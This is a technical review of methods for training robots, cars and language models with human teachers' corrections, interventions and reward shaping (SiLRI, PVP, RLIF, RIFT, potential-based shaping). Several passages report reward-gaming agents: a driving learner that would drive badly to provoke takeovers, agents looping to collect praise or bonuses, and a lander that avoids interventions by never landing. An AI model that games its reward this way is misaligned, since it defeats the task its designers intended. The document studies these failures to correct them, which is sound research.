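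In all these experiments the teacher was a program that could compute its action probabilities in any state. The schedules also reduced the penalty in all states at the same time, though a learner may outperform its teacher in some states long before it does in others.

### Language models: from a constant penalty to one for failures

The most widely used policy constraint keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself. According to Poyarkov and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on demonstrations by supervised learning, then improved it with PPO, using a second model's predictions of human preferences as the reward. They subtracted a KL penalty for drifting from the supervised model. The reward is itself an estimate, so the penalty has the same effect as a large α in the example with the mistaken critic. It lowers the probability of answers that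 the reward model scores highly but the supervised model would hardly ever give.

A recent method applies the teacher's penalty only where the learner has failed. Gao and colleagues trained small language models to call software tools, with a larger model as the teacher. The teacher scored each word fragment of an attempt, but skipped attempts that had earned full or almost full marks. The smallest learner reached 19.0% on a standard test of tool use with this method, compared with 16.5% when the teacher scored every attempt and 13.3% when it scored the same number of attempts chosen at random. As the learner improved, the share of attempts that received the penalty fell from 84% to 56% without a preset schedule.

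*Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026) does the same for single turns in a coding agent's work. When a turn breaks a rule, such as a required message format, the teacher is the same model with a written hint placed just before that turn. The learner-to-teacher penalty applies only to that turn. Training on reward alone never taught the model to include a table in its final message, because the model never produced one to reward. With the targeted penalty, it included the table 85% of the time and still solved a third of the coding problems, as before. In a harder test, every turn had to include a status report in verse. Giving the hint on all turns, instead of only on turns that broke the rule, reduced the share of coding problems solved.

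### SiLRI: a limit for each state

A robot learning from a human teacher gets its reward only at the end of the task, and no program checks each step along the way. SiLRI, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses the consistency of the teacher's corrections to decide where the policy should stay close to the teacher. Zhao and colleagues looked at 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. People's movements were similar when picking up the knot but varied widely in the parts that needed precision. SiLRI imitates people closely where they agree and relies more on the critic where they don't.

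The first component is a neural network that models the human. For each state, it outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with mean and standard deviation σ. It trains by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and every later intervention. Zhao and colleagues update it only after 50 new human actions, because continuous training can shrink σ until it is too small to indicate uncertainty in any state.

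The second component is the limit. The derivation starts by requiring the KL divergence from the learner to the human model to stay below some number ε. If both policies are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, this divergence equals d²/(2σ²) plus a term that is never negative, where d is the distance between the two mean actions. The requirement therefore implies

d² ≤ 2εσ²

so the permitted distance grows in proportion to σ. (The published proof ends with a tighter limit that does not follow from its earlier steps, but this one does.) In training, SiLRI uses a different formula:

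d² ≤ 6σ + 0.1

Here σ is the average over the six dimensions of the arm's movement, each of which runs from −1 to 1. The 6 in the formula is the number of dimensions, and Zhao and colleagues added the 0.1 to relax the limit. If σ is 0.05, the robot's action may be up to 0.63 from the human's mean action, about five times the typical distance of the human's own actions from that mean. If σ is 0.3, it may be up to 1.38 away, about twice the typical distance. A sixfold increase in σ roughly doubles the permitted distance, and the limit is fairly loose even where people agree.

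The third component is a multiplier λ(s), a penalty weight that a separate network sets for each state. Training raises λ(s) in states where d² exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, in states where d² is within the limit. The multiplier network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the other networks, because training becomes unstable when the multiplier rises too quickly.

The actor then minimises the average over states of

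[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × d²] / (1 + λ(s))

where π(s) is the robot's mean action. When λ(s) is zero, only the critic matters. When it is very large, the actor simply imitates. Dividing by 1 + λ(s) keeps a large multiplier from producing huge updates. The critic itself learns from the task reward by ordinary temporal-difference updates, on batches drawn equally from human data and recent experience. Nothing in SiLRI changes the values to reflect the teacher's opinion.

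Suppose that in some state the critic's estimate rises by 1 point for each unit of distance from the human's action. The actor balances that gain against the penalty and settles at a distance of d = 1/(2λ). With λ = 2, the robot would move only 0.25 away. If σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.63, so λ falls and the robot moves further out until it reaches the limit at λ = 0.79. If the action the critic rates highest lies inside the limit, λ keeps falling towards zero and imitation stops, whether or not some imitation would still help.

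### SiLRI on eight robot tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on two types of robot arm. The eight tasks were moving a piece of bread, picking up a spoon, folding a rag, opening a cabinet, closing a trash bin, pushing a T-shaped block into place, hanging a Chinese knot and inserting a USB plug. Each training run began with 20 demonstrations and lasted 40 to 65 minutes. All success rates, including those measured during training, are for the robot acting autonomously.

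The comparison included HIL-SERL, which puts corrections in a replay buffer without penalising the policy, and HG-DAgger, which only imitates. A third method, ConRFT, combines reinforcement learning with an imitation loss at a fixed weight of 0.5. SiLRI, HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger used the same networks and settings, while ConRFT used its own published code.

SiLRI reached 90% success 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. On the cabinet, SiLRI took about 15 minutes. ConRFT reached a similar level 10 minutes later and HIL-SERL 20 minutes later. HG-DAgger was the best method for the first 10 minutes, but it did not keep its gains. After 60 minutes on the knot, SiLRI succeeded every time, while HG-DAgger had fallen to 40% as more clumsy human corrections entered its training data. HG-DAgger also needed about 20 more steps than SiLRI to open the cabinet and 25 more to close the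 trash bin. SiLRI was faster than the human operators at closing the bin and inserting the plug.

These conditions were difficult for HIL-SERL. Objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier studies, and the arm could rotate freely. HIL-SERL therefore had to explore far more possibilities before its critic's estimates became useful. Pulling the policy towards human actions early in training saves the most time in such a large space.

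After training, Zhao and colleagues ran 15 trials of each method on four tasks. They then ran 15 more in which they moved the object just as the robot was about to reach it or while the robot was pushing it. The table gives success rates without and with this disturbance.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close trash bin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 47% | 100% → 93% |
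| Push T-shaped block | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 47% → 27% | 67% → 47% |
| Hang Chinese knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
| Pick up spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 60% | 87% → 80% |

Each trial accounts for about 7 percentage points, so small differences mean little. HG-DAgger's drop on the trash bin is much too large to be chance. It had learned what to do along the usual path but little about how to recover once off it. SiLRI's large drop on the knot has a similar cause. The arm usually reached the knot's new position, but the gripper, the only part that Zhao and colleagues had trained by plain behaviour cloning, failed to close.

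On the trash bin task, removing the critic from SiLRI sharply reduced performance. Without the imitation term, which constrains the policy, the robot reached about the same final level but took 13 minutes longer. With λ fixed at 0.5 in every state, the robot could do the task alone after 10 minutes, as soon as with the full method, but it got worse as further poor corrections came in.

The result for the fixed weight agrees with the Kickstarting result for a constant penalty, but it does not show that the weight has to vary by state. On the cabinet task, SiLRI's average multiplier also faded, rising above 1 early in training and later settling at around 0.3. Zhao and colleagues did not compare SiLRI with a single weight for all states that follows the same decline. They also did not test a multiplier for each state with a limit that ignores human inconsistency, so the contribution of σ remains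 unknown.

The last experiment used two operators on the T-shaped block. The skilled one took 99 steps on average to finish the task, and the unskilled one took 125. Between minutes 50 and 60 of training, SiLRI's success rate was about 74%, averaged across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a lower confidence bound as low as 40%. The direction of the result fits the theory, because a learner with a critic can reject a poor correction, while an imitator can't. But the experiment had only one training run per operator, so it is weak evidence about how much skill matters.

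### BEE: a limit for each joint

SiLRI averages σ over all dimensions of a movement, but a person may be precise in one and careless in another. *BEE*, by Zhao and colleagues, measured how much human corrections varied in each of the seven joints of a robot arm plugging in a phone charger. The spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent. With a single limit for the whole arm, a joint where people disagreed used up the largest share of the permitted distance.

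BEE therefore divides the squared distance in each dimension by the variance of human corrections in that dimension, then averages the results. A distance of 0.1 counts nine times as much in a joint with a standard deviation of 0.1 as in one with 0.3. The human model also takes as input the action proposed by a large pre-trained robot model, and predicts how a person would correct it. A learned multiplier enforces the limit, as in SiLRI.

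On three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, compared with 38.8% for the pre-trained model alone. Two other methods of improving the same model, RLT and DSRL, reached 57.5% and 42.1%. RLT also uses human corrections, but DSRL cannot. People controlled 30.5% of the training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. The largest gain was in hanging a bag of snacks on a rack, where the pre-trained model never succeeded and BEE succeeded 85% of the time.

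RLT differs from BEE in several ways, so replacing BEE's separate limits with a single one for each state, and changing nothing else, tests the limit more directly. This did not affect success on the phone charger, where the pre-trained model already succeeded in 90% of trials, but it considerably reduced success on the snack bag. Removing the pre-trained model's proposal from the human model reduced success on the snack bag even more, so much of BEE's advantage comes from predicting corrections well, not just from how tightly the policy follows them.

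### OHP-RL: letting the critic set the weight

Inconsistency is an indirect sign that a teacher's action is poor. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the critic to compare the person's action with the robot's. In each state where a person has intervened, it subtracts the critic's estimate for the robot's current choice from its estimate for the person's action, and converts the difference, x, into a weight between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weight is 0.5 when the two estimates are equal and rises as the person's action looks better. A small network learns to predict these weights, while further training on the robot's own experience pulls the network's predictions towards zero in states without interventions.

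The actor's loss takes the distance to the person's action minus the distance to the action the person rejected, and multiplies the result by this weight. This draws the policy towards the correction and pushes it away from the mistake. The critic learns only from what happened in the task. Because success is worth 1 and nothing else earns a reward, differences between values should mostly lie between −1 and 1, which keeps the target weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. The critic can weaken but not eliminate the teacher's influence in a state where a person has intervened.

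Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks and tested it without human help. The "value labels" column gives results for their modified version of Peng and colleagues' value-shaping method.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Value labels | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

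Both methods that constrain the policy did better than the others on the two harder tasks. OHP-RL clearly outperformed SiLRI only with the ball. When Mo and colleagues replaced the learned weight with a fixed weight of 0.5 on the bell task, success fell from 100% to 76%. A version with a target weight of 0.5 wherever a person had intervened, and zero elsewhere, still succeeded every time, though it took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Success on this easy task depended more on limiting the penalty to states like those where people had intervened than on the critic's comparison of the two actions.

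In the main sandbag experiment, Mo and colleagues had operators move the robot to a state near the desired path at each intervention. In a second version, operators only moved it away from danger, to a safe region that might be no closer to the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. SiLRI relaxes its limit when people's interventions are inconsistent, but an operator who always retreats to safety may be consistent. The human model would then have a small σ, and the limit would hold the robot close to a movement that does not help it finish the task.

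## Learning values from the teacher's interventions alone

SiLRI and OHP-RL need a task reward, but for some tasks nobody has a good way to compute one. A program that rewards a robot for unfolding a cloth, for example, has to recognise the cloth in all the shapes it can take. Two methods learn the critic's values entirely from what the teacher does, without a task reward. Peng and colleagues' Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) treats the teacher's actions as examples of high value. RLIF treats each takeover as a penalty and does not require the teacher's actions to be good.

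### Proxy Value Propagation step by step

While a person supervises the learner's driving, PVP records data in two buffers. One stores the steps the learner drove by itself. The other stores the steps where the person took over, with the state, the person's action, and the action the learner would have taken.

The critic minimises the sum of two losses. The first covers only the human-controlled steps and sets the +1 and −1 labels:

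(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_learner) + 1)²

The second loss is the ordinary temporal-difference error with the reward left out, and it covers the steps in both buffers:

(Q(s,a) − γ × max Q(s′,a′))²

A critic that gave every action a value of zero would satisfy the second loss perfectly, so all the information in the values comes from the labels.

A short chain of states shows how the labels spread. A car drives itself straight through states 1, 2 and 3. In state 4 it is about to hit a parked truck, so the person takes over and steers around it. Steering gets +1 and driving straight gets −1. All other estimates start at zero, γ is 0.99, and each pass moves every unlabelled estimate all the way to its target.

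| | State 1, straight | State 2, straight | State 3, straight | State 4, steer | State 4, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | +1 | −1 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +1 | −1 |
| After pass 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the car could also turn in state 2 into a side street where no person had ever driven. No label would reach that turn, so its estimate would stay near zero. The learner would therefore drive straight on, even though nobody had ever corrected it in state 2.

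When the target uses the maximum, the −1 does not spread to earlier states, because the maximum excludes it. For continuous control, however, PVP builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose target instead uses the value of the action the actor chooses, so the −1 can spread for a while. The target in state 3 is −0.99 while the actor still drives straight in state 4, and it becomes +0.99 once the actor has learned to steer. PVP therefore teaches the learner to get out of trouble the way the person did, but not to avoid it.

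Each training batch contains equal numbers of human and learner steps. Takeovers become rare as the learner improves, so random sampling would draw few human steps. If one stored step in twenty were human-controlled, a random batch of 100 would contain about five. Peng and colleagues found that without this balance, a car might never learn to accelerate at the start of an episode, however often the driver had demonstrated it, because the manoeuvre takes so few steps.

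### HACO and unbounded values

PVP grew out of HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), an earlier method from the same group. HACO also raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action it replaced, but sets no target for either value. It samples from a single buffer, and its policy picks actions with some randomness. Peng and colleagues say its faults include jittery driving, forgetting, and trouble with rare but crucial manoeuvres.

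Multiplying out PVP's first loss shows what the targets add:

Q(s, a_human)² + Q(s, a_learner)² + 2 − 2 × (Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_learner))

The last term favours a wide gap between the two values, as HACO does. On its own, it would be lower for a gap of 200 than for a gap of 2. The squared terms stop the gap from growing past 2.

The difference between HACO and PVP was largest when people drove with a gamepad, because they tend to push the stick as far as it will go, and HACO's critic can give such extreme actions ever higher values. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, cars trained with HACO reached their destination in 0% of tests when the teacher had used a gamepad, 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. Cars trained with PVP reached it in 92%, 86% and 81% of tests, respectively.

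### Why a reward for human-controlled steps fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks the data to learn from a reward of +1 for every human action and −1 for every action the human replaced, although this approach seems simpler. A temporal-difference target needs the state that followed the action, and the car never carried out the replaced action. Trying that action to see what follows could mean hitting the truck.

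With only the +1 left, a human-controlled step earns 1, while a step that the learner drives well earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the learner's discounted return would be 100 if the person never gave back the controls, and zero if it drove perfectly alone. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that such a learner learned nothing useful, however much people helped. It could maximise its reward by driving badly so that the person always took over. The Q-learning agent that could collect praise forever by stepping back and forth had the same incentive not to finish its task.

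PVP also uses +1 but avoids this problem. Its label sets the value of an action instead of adding to a running total, so a takeover of 100 steps is worth no more than a takeover of one. The −1 applies directly to the action that the person overrode and doesn't require a next state.

### PVP in simulated driving

Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences and experience of video games. After practising, the students supervised learners in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The students took over when they saw danger, a broken traffic rule, or driving unlike their own. A run of 40,000 steps took about an hour. Tests used 50 scenes that the learner had not trained on. A second set of runs used CARLA, a town simulator, with training and testing on the same streets.

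IWR in the table is an imitation method that gives extra weight to interventions. The learners had no access to the task reward except in the row labeled as using it.

| Method | MetaDrive: human steps | MetaDrive: success | CARLA: human steps | CARLA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 7.3% | 5,000 | 20% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% | 6,800 | 47% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 46.5% | 5,700 | 60% |
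| HACO | 19,200 | 13.9% | 4,800 | 40% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% | 6,600 | 73% |
| PVP without propagation | 13,500 | 22.0% | – | – |
| PVP with task reward | 12,800 | 75.5% | 4,400 | 47% |

In MetaDrive, PVP beat the next-best method with a human teacher by 39 percentage points and used less than half as much human driving. Its lead was smaller in CARLA, where both IWR and HACO used less human driving than PVP. TD3, trained on the task reward with no human, reached 70% in MetaDrive after a million steps and never succeeded in CARLA.

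Peng and colleagues ran most of the human-supervised baselines and the altered versions of PVP only once, so luck could have affected those results. For every run, they also tested several saved versions of the learner and reported the best one, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. The gap in MetaDrive is still probably too large for luck to explain.

The PVP learner also did not match its human teachers. It crashed 0.90 times per test episode, while the human drivers crashed 0.39 times per episode and reached the destination 97% of the time. During training, PVP had 77 crashes and TD3 had 1,740, but TD3 trained for 25 times as many steps, so both crashed about twice per thousand steps.

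Without propagation, success in MetaDrive fell to 22%, so the labels alone were not enough. In CARLA, removing either equal sampling or the learner's own driving data reduced success from 73% to 33%. A version whose policy added randomness to its actions succeeded only 20% of the time and needed 12,300 human steps. The drivers reported that its frequent swerving made it hard to react in time. However, removing the randomness from HACO did not improve its performance.

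Surprisingly, adding the task reward did not help. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simulators' rewards may not match what people want from a driver. Another possible cause is that the two signals use different scales. The simulator gives roughly one point per metre of progress and ten for arriving, so the expected future reward in an ordinary state can be dozens of points, while the label trains the same estimate towards 1.

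### RLIF: each takeover as a penalty

A person may take over at the right moment and then act badly. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has noticed a mistake, but a car that copies the braking learns little about avoiding the danger. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the timing of the takeover as the reward. The learner's last action before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0, including the steps the person controls. RLIF then runs unmodified RLPD, the algorithm that draws half of each batch from earlier data.

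In the truck example, the person takes over in state 4, so driving straight in state 3 gets −1. If the car could have steered in state 3 without provoking a takeover, steering is worth 0. That makes the best value in state 3 also 0, so no penalty reaches state 2. If every action in state 3 leads to a takeover, a value of −0.99 passes to the action in state 2 that led there. The penalty spreads back to the last state where the learner could still have avoided the takeover. Unlike PVP, RLIF therefore teaches the learner to avoid states that lead to a takeover. *Res-HIL* spreads the penalty in advance, with smaller amounts for earlier steps, and adds it to a task reward.

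### When the expert intervenes, and what follows

RLIF can work only if takeovers are more likely when the learner acts badly. Luo and colleagues model this with two separate abilities. The expert has a policy of their own, which may be poor, and a reference value function Q_ref, which they use to judge actions. They intervene with probability β when

Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ

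and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The threshold δ is the amount of lost value that the expert tolerates. With β = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, an expert who values their own action at 0.80 would ignore a learner's action worth 0.75 in 95% of cases, and would override one worth 0.60 in 95% of cases.

The theoretical result limits how far a learner that minimises takeovers can fall short of the best possible policy. If V* is the best achievable expected reward, V_exp is what the expert's own policy earns and V_ref is what the policy behind the expert's judgement earns, then

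V* − V_learner ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the expert or the reference policy, whichever is more often. For DAgger, the family of imitation methods that includes HG-DAgger, the first term is simply V* − V_exp.

For example, let V* be 100, V_ref 70 and V_exp 50, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. The last term is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 10. RLIF falls short by at most 30 + 10 = 40 points, and DAgger by at most 50 + 10 = 60. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller upper bound on the loss does not guarantee a smaller loss in any particular case.

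The proof also assumes a stricter expert than the rule above describes, one that compares the learner's action with what the reference policy would do. The rule compares it with the expert's own action, so a learner that copied a poor expert exactly would provoke only the 5% of takeovers that happen by mistake. Because the experiments use this rule, the bound does not guarantee that a learner will outperform a weak expert in them.

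### Experiments with weak experts

Luo and colleagues trained simulated experts with different levels of skill at three tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs, and hopping on one. A score of 100 matches a near-optimal reference expert. In the RLIF column, experts intervene according to the rule above, and their judgement about when to intervene is good regardless of their skill at the task.

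| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF did much better than its weak experts, and its lead over HG-DAgger was greatest when the expert was poor. HG-DAgger did better than RLIF in one comparison, scoring 113 with the strongest walker and random takeovers covering 85% of the steps.

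Besides learning from the weak experts, the learners began every run with 10 to 50 recordings from high-quality expert datasets, with the rewards set to zero. Behaviour cloning on these recordings scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper. These recordings may explain why RLIF did so well on the hopper with random takeovers, which give no information about which actions are bad.

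A further test on the walker, which varied the expert's skill separately from the reference values behind its judgement, showed that RLIF benefits more from a teacher who recognises mistakes than from one who performs well. An expert who scored only 20 at walking trained a learner to 103 when the reference values came from a policy that scored 110. The learner reached 67 with values from a policy that scored 60, and 34 with values from one that scored 10. An expert who scored 110 but used the worst reference values produced an average of 79, with very large differences between runs.

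Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm that started from five imperfect demonstrations. After about 20 minutes, the arm could insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding in 20 of 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20. These tests show that the timing of a real person's interventions can be informative enough to learn from, at least when the person is experienced and trying to interrupt poor behaviour.

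### When the teacher steps in for the wrong reasons

A learner that only minimises takeovers has no basis for choosing among behaviours that never cause one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The teacher intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF learner avoided interventions by staying away from the ground and never landed.

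They explain the result by describing each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The intervention rate is the sum of these shares, each weighted by the teacher's probability of intervening. If the teacher objects to every action except the best one, a single policy has the lowest rate. If the teacher objects to only one action in one state, almost any policy achieves it, including useless ones.

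Among policies that provoke no interventions, RLIF behaves as if the task reward were zero everywhere. Its underlying algorithm gives a small bonus for varied actions, so RLIF favours the policy in this group that acts most randomly, regardless of how well it does the task.

Their remedy, RIFT, brings back a policy constraint. It starts from a prior policy π₀, for example one cloned from demonstrations, and maximises the discounted sum of

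−(probability of intervention) − ω × KL(π, π₀)

With a small ω, the learner's first priority is to avoid interventions, and its second is to stay close to the prior policy. On the landing task, with a simulated expert that compared action values, RIFT succeeded in 99% of attempts and RLIF in 62%. RLIF here was RIFT with ω set to zero, not the original program, which had demonstrations in its buffer. The gain depends on what the prior policy has learned. Pronovost and colleagues also used a prior policy trained only to avoid interventions. That policy landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate.

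How a program records an emergency stop can also change the goal. If the critic treats the stop as the end of the episode, the learner loses all the reward it could have earned later. Pronovost and colleagues removed the intervention penalty and found that this lost reward alone made the learner avoid interventions at the expense of landing. RIFT therefore treats a stop as an interruption and still counts the value of the next state.

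If the teacher is overcautious, the learner may have to give up good behaviour to avoid takeovers. Xue, An and Yan give an example from MetaDrive in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. A program trained to imitate people's takeovers assigned a high probability of intervention to a car that was driving safely, probably because people had been nervous near danger. Under RLIF, if a person takes over whenever the car passes a parked truck but not when it stops behind one, the car learns to value stopping more than passing.

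Such mistakes do not always ruin the task. In another landing test, Pronovost and colleagues had the teacher object even to descents that a good pilot would make. RLIF again stayed away from the ground, but RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert or its prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

PVP gives the learner more direction, because the person's actions also show it what to do. But PVP labels those actions +1 whether or not the person had a good reason for them. If the person slows down needlessly beside the truck, slowing down gets +1 and driving on at a safe speed gets −1. PVP also labels the learner's proposed action −1 at every step of a takeover, even after the danger has passed and the proposed action is almost the same as the person's. If the two actions are identical, the labels contradict each other and average to zero.

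Peng and colleagues assume that people always demonstrate the desired actions, and acknowledge that poor ones will damage learning. The appendix they cite for this contains no experiment with poor teachers, only a limit on how often undesired actions occur while the person and the learner share control:

expected discounted number of undesired actions ≤ (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

Here κ is the chance per step that the person lets an undesired action through, ε is the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and ψ is the intervention rate. With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.74. This limit applies only while the person is supervising, so it does not cover mistakes the learner makes when driving alone.

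## Adding the teacher's guidance to values learned from task reward

PVP and RLIF learn only from the teacher, so they cannot find out that the teacher was wrong. When a task also has a reward, a learner can estimate action values from that reward and use the teacher's guidance to adjust them. The simplest adjustment is a bonus for agreeing with the teacher, but a bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the two-action example, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 1.0. If the learner gets an extra 0.5 whenever it picks A, the teacher's usual choice, A's total reward becomes 1.1. A learner that maximises its total reward will settle on A and earn 0.6 from the task itself, however long it trains. Any bonus below 0.4 would leave B ahead, but a designer who knew the size of that gap would already know that B is better, without a teacher.

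A bonus, even a small one, can also draw a learner into a loop, as praise did with Q-learning in the grid experiment. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They added a bonus that seemed reasonable, and the program rode in circles to collect it.

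### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. At each step, the learner receives the task reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

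Suppose a robot brings a plug to a socket in three steps. The states along the way have potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the finished state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.648 |
| Total | | | | −0.20 |

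The robot gets encouragement early and pays it back at the end. The total is exactly minus the potential of the first state. This is no coincidence, because the discounted bonuses along any path of T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, whether it is direct, roundabout or full of loops, and the best path is still the best. In terms of action values,

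Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

In the two-action example, a potential of 0.5 in the starting state lowers A's value to 0.1 and B's to 0.5, so B's value is still 0.4 higher.

The potential must be zero when the episode ends. Otherwise, if the robot could end the episode by dropping the plug beside the socket, and that state kept a potential of 0.8, the robot would be rewarded for a near miss. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential learned from data will not meet this condition unless the designer enforces it. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse of their theorem, that without further knowledge of how the environment works, no other bonus that depends only on the states and the action is certain to preserve the best policy.

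### A head start for the values

A potential-based bonus has the same effect as giving the learner better initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts with each action value raised by Φ(s). In the first step of the plug example, with no task reward, the first learner's error is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.25, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. Wiewiora proved that the two learners make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in a state, as they do in most common methods.

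The equivalence explains why such a bonus is safe, since experience can overwrite any first guess. It also shows why the bonus may help little. A potential over states can't represent a person's opinion that action A is better than action B unless the two actions lead to different states. When Knox and Stone converted a trainer's approval into a potential over states, the approval had less influence than it did under any of their other methods. Potentials suit a teacher who can name good intermediate states. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Okudo and Yamada in which people supply such states, which are easier to provide than numbers.

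A bad potential can also slow learning down. Wiewiora points out that in tasks with a single goal, a learner whose values start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. In a deterministic environment, values that start too high keep this time polynomial. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the slower learner may never learn it in practice.

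Neural networks and replay buffers weaken the theory further. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with deep networks, although it should make no difference to the best policy. A teacher who keeps giving advice also changes the potential during training. The terms still cancel if each bonus uses the old state's potential when the learner leaves it and the new state's potential when the learner enters it. They no longer cancel if a program later updates only the second term of a stored bonus. Updating both terms makes the bonus valid for the current potential, but the critic's targets then move every time the potential changes.

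### Potentials for actions, and a guarantee that failed

To let advice distinguish between actions, Wiewiora and two colleagues extended the potential to pairs of states and actions in 2003:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

The same cancellation now gives Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), where the amount subtracted depends on the action. Suppose the designer gives A a potential of 0.5 and B a potential of 0. Picking A then brings a bonus of −0.5, so its shaped value is 0.1 while B's is 1.0. Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a high potential therefore discourages the action it was meant to promote. To correct for this, the learner has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. It then compares 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 with 1.0 and correctly picks B. Early in training, when both shaped values are zero, it compares 0.5 with 0 and tries A first, as the teacher advised.

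Brys and Taylor also describe how to turn demonstrations into such a potential. Each recorded action adds a bell-shaped bump around the state where the teacher took it, so an action has a high potential if the teacher took the same action in a nearby state.

People often find it more natural to say "reward this action" than to write down a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which promised to convert any such reward into a safe one. It learns a second value function Φ from the negative of the advice, and uses Φ as the potential. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

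Φ(s,a) = −advice + γΦ(s′,a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = advice. The learner therefore receives the advice as a bonus, as the designers intended. They believed that if Φ started at zero, the learner could use its shaped values directly, without adding the potential back.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong. The amount to add back is the current potential, which changes during training, not the initial one. In the two-action example, advice of 0.5 for A drives Φ(A) to −0.5. The bonus for A is then 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, so DPBA is equivalent to the plain bonus and A looks worth 1.1 again.

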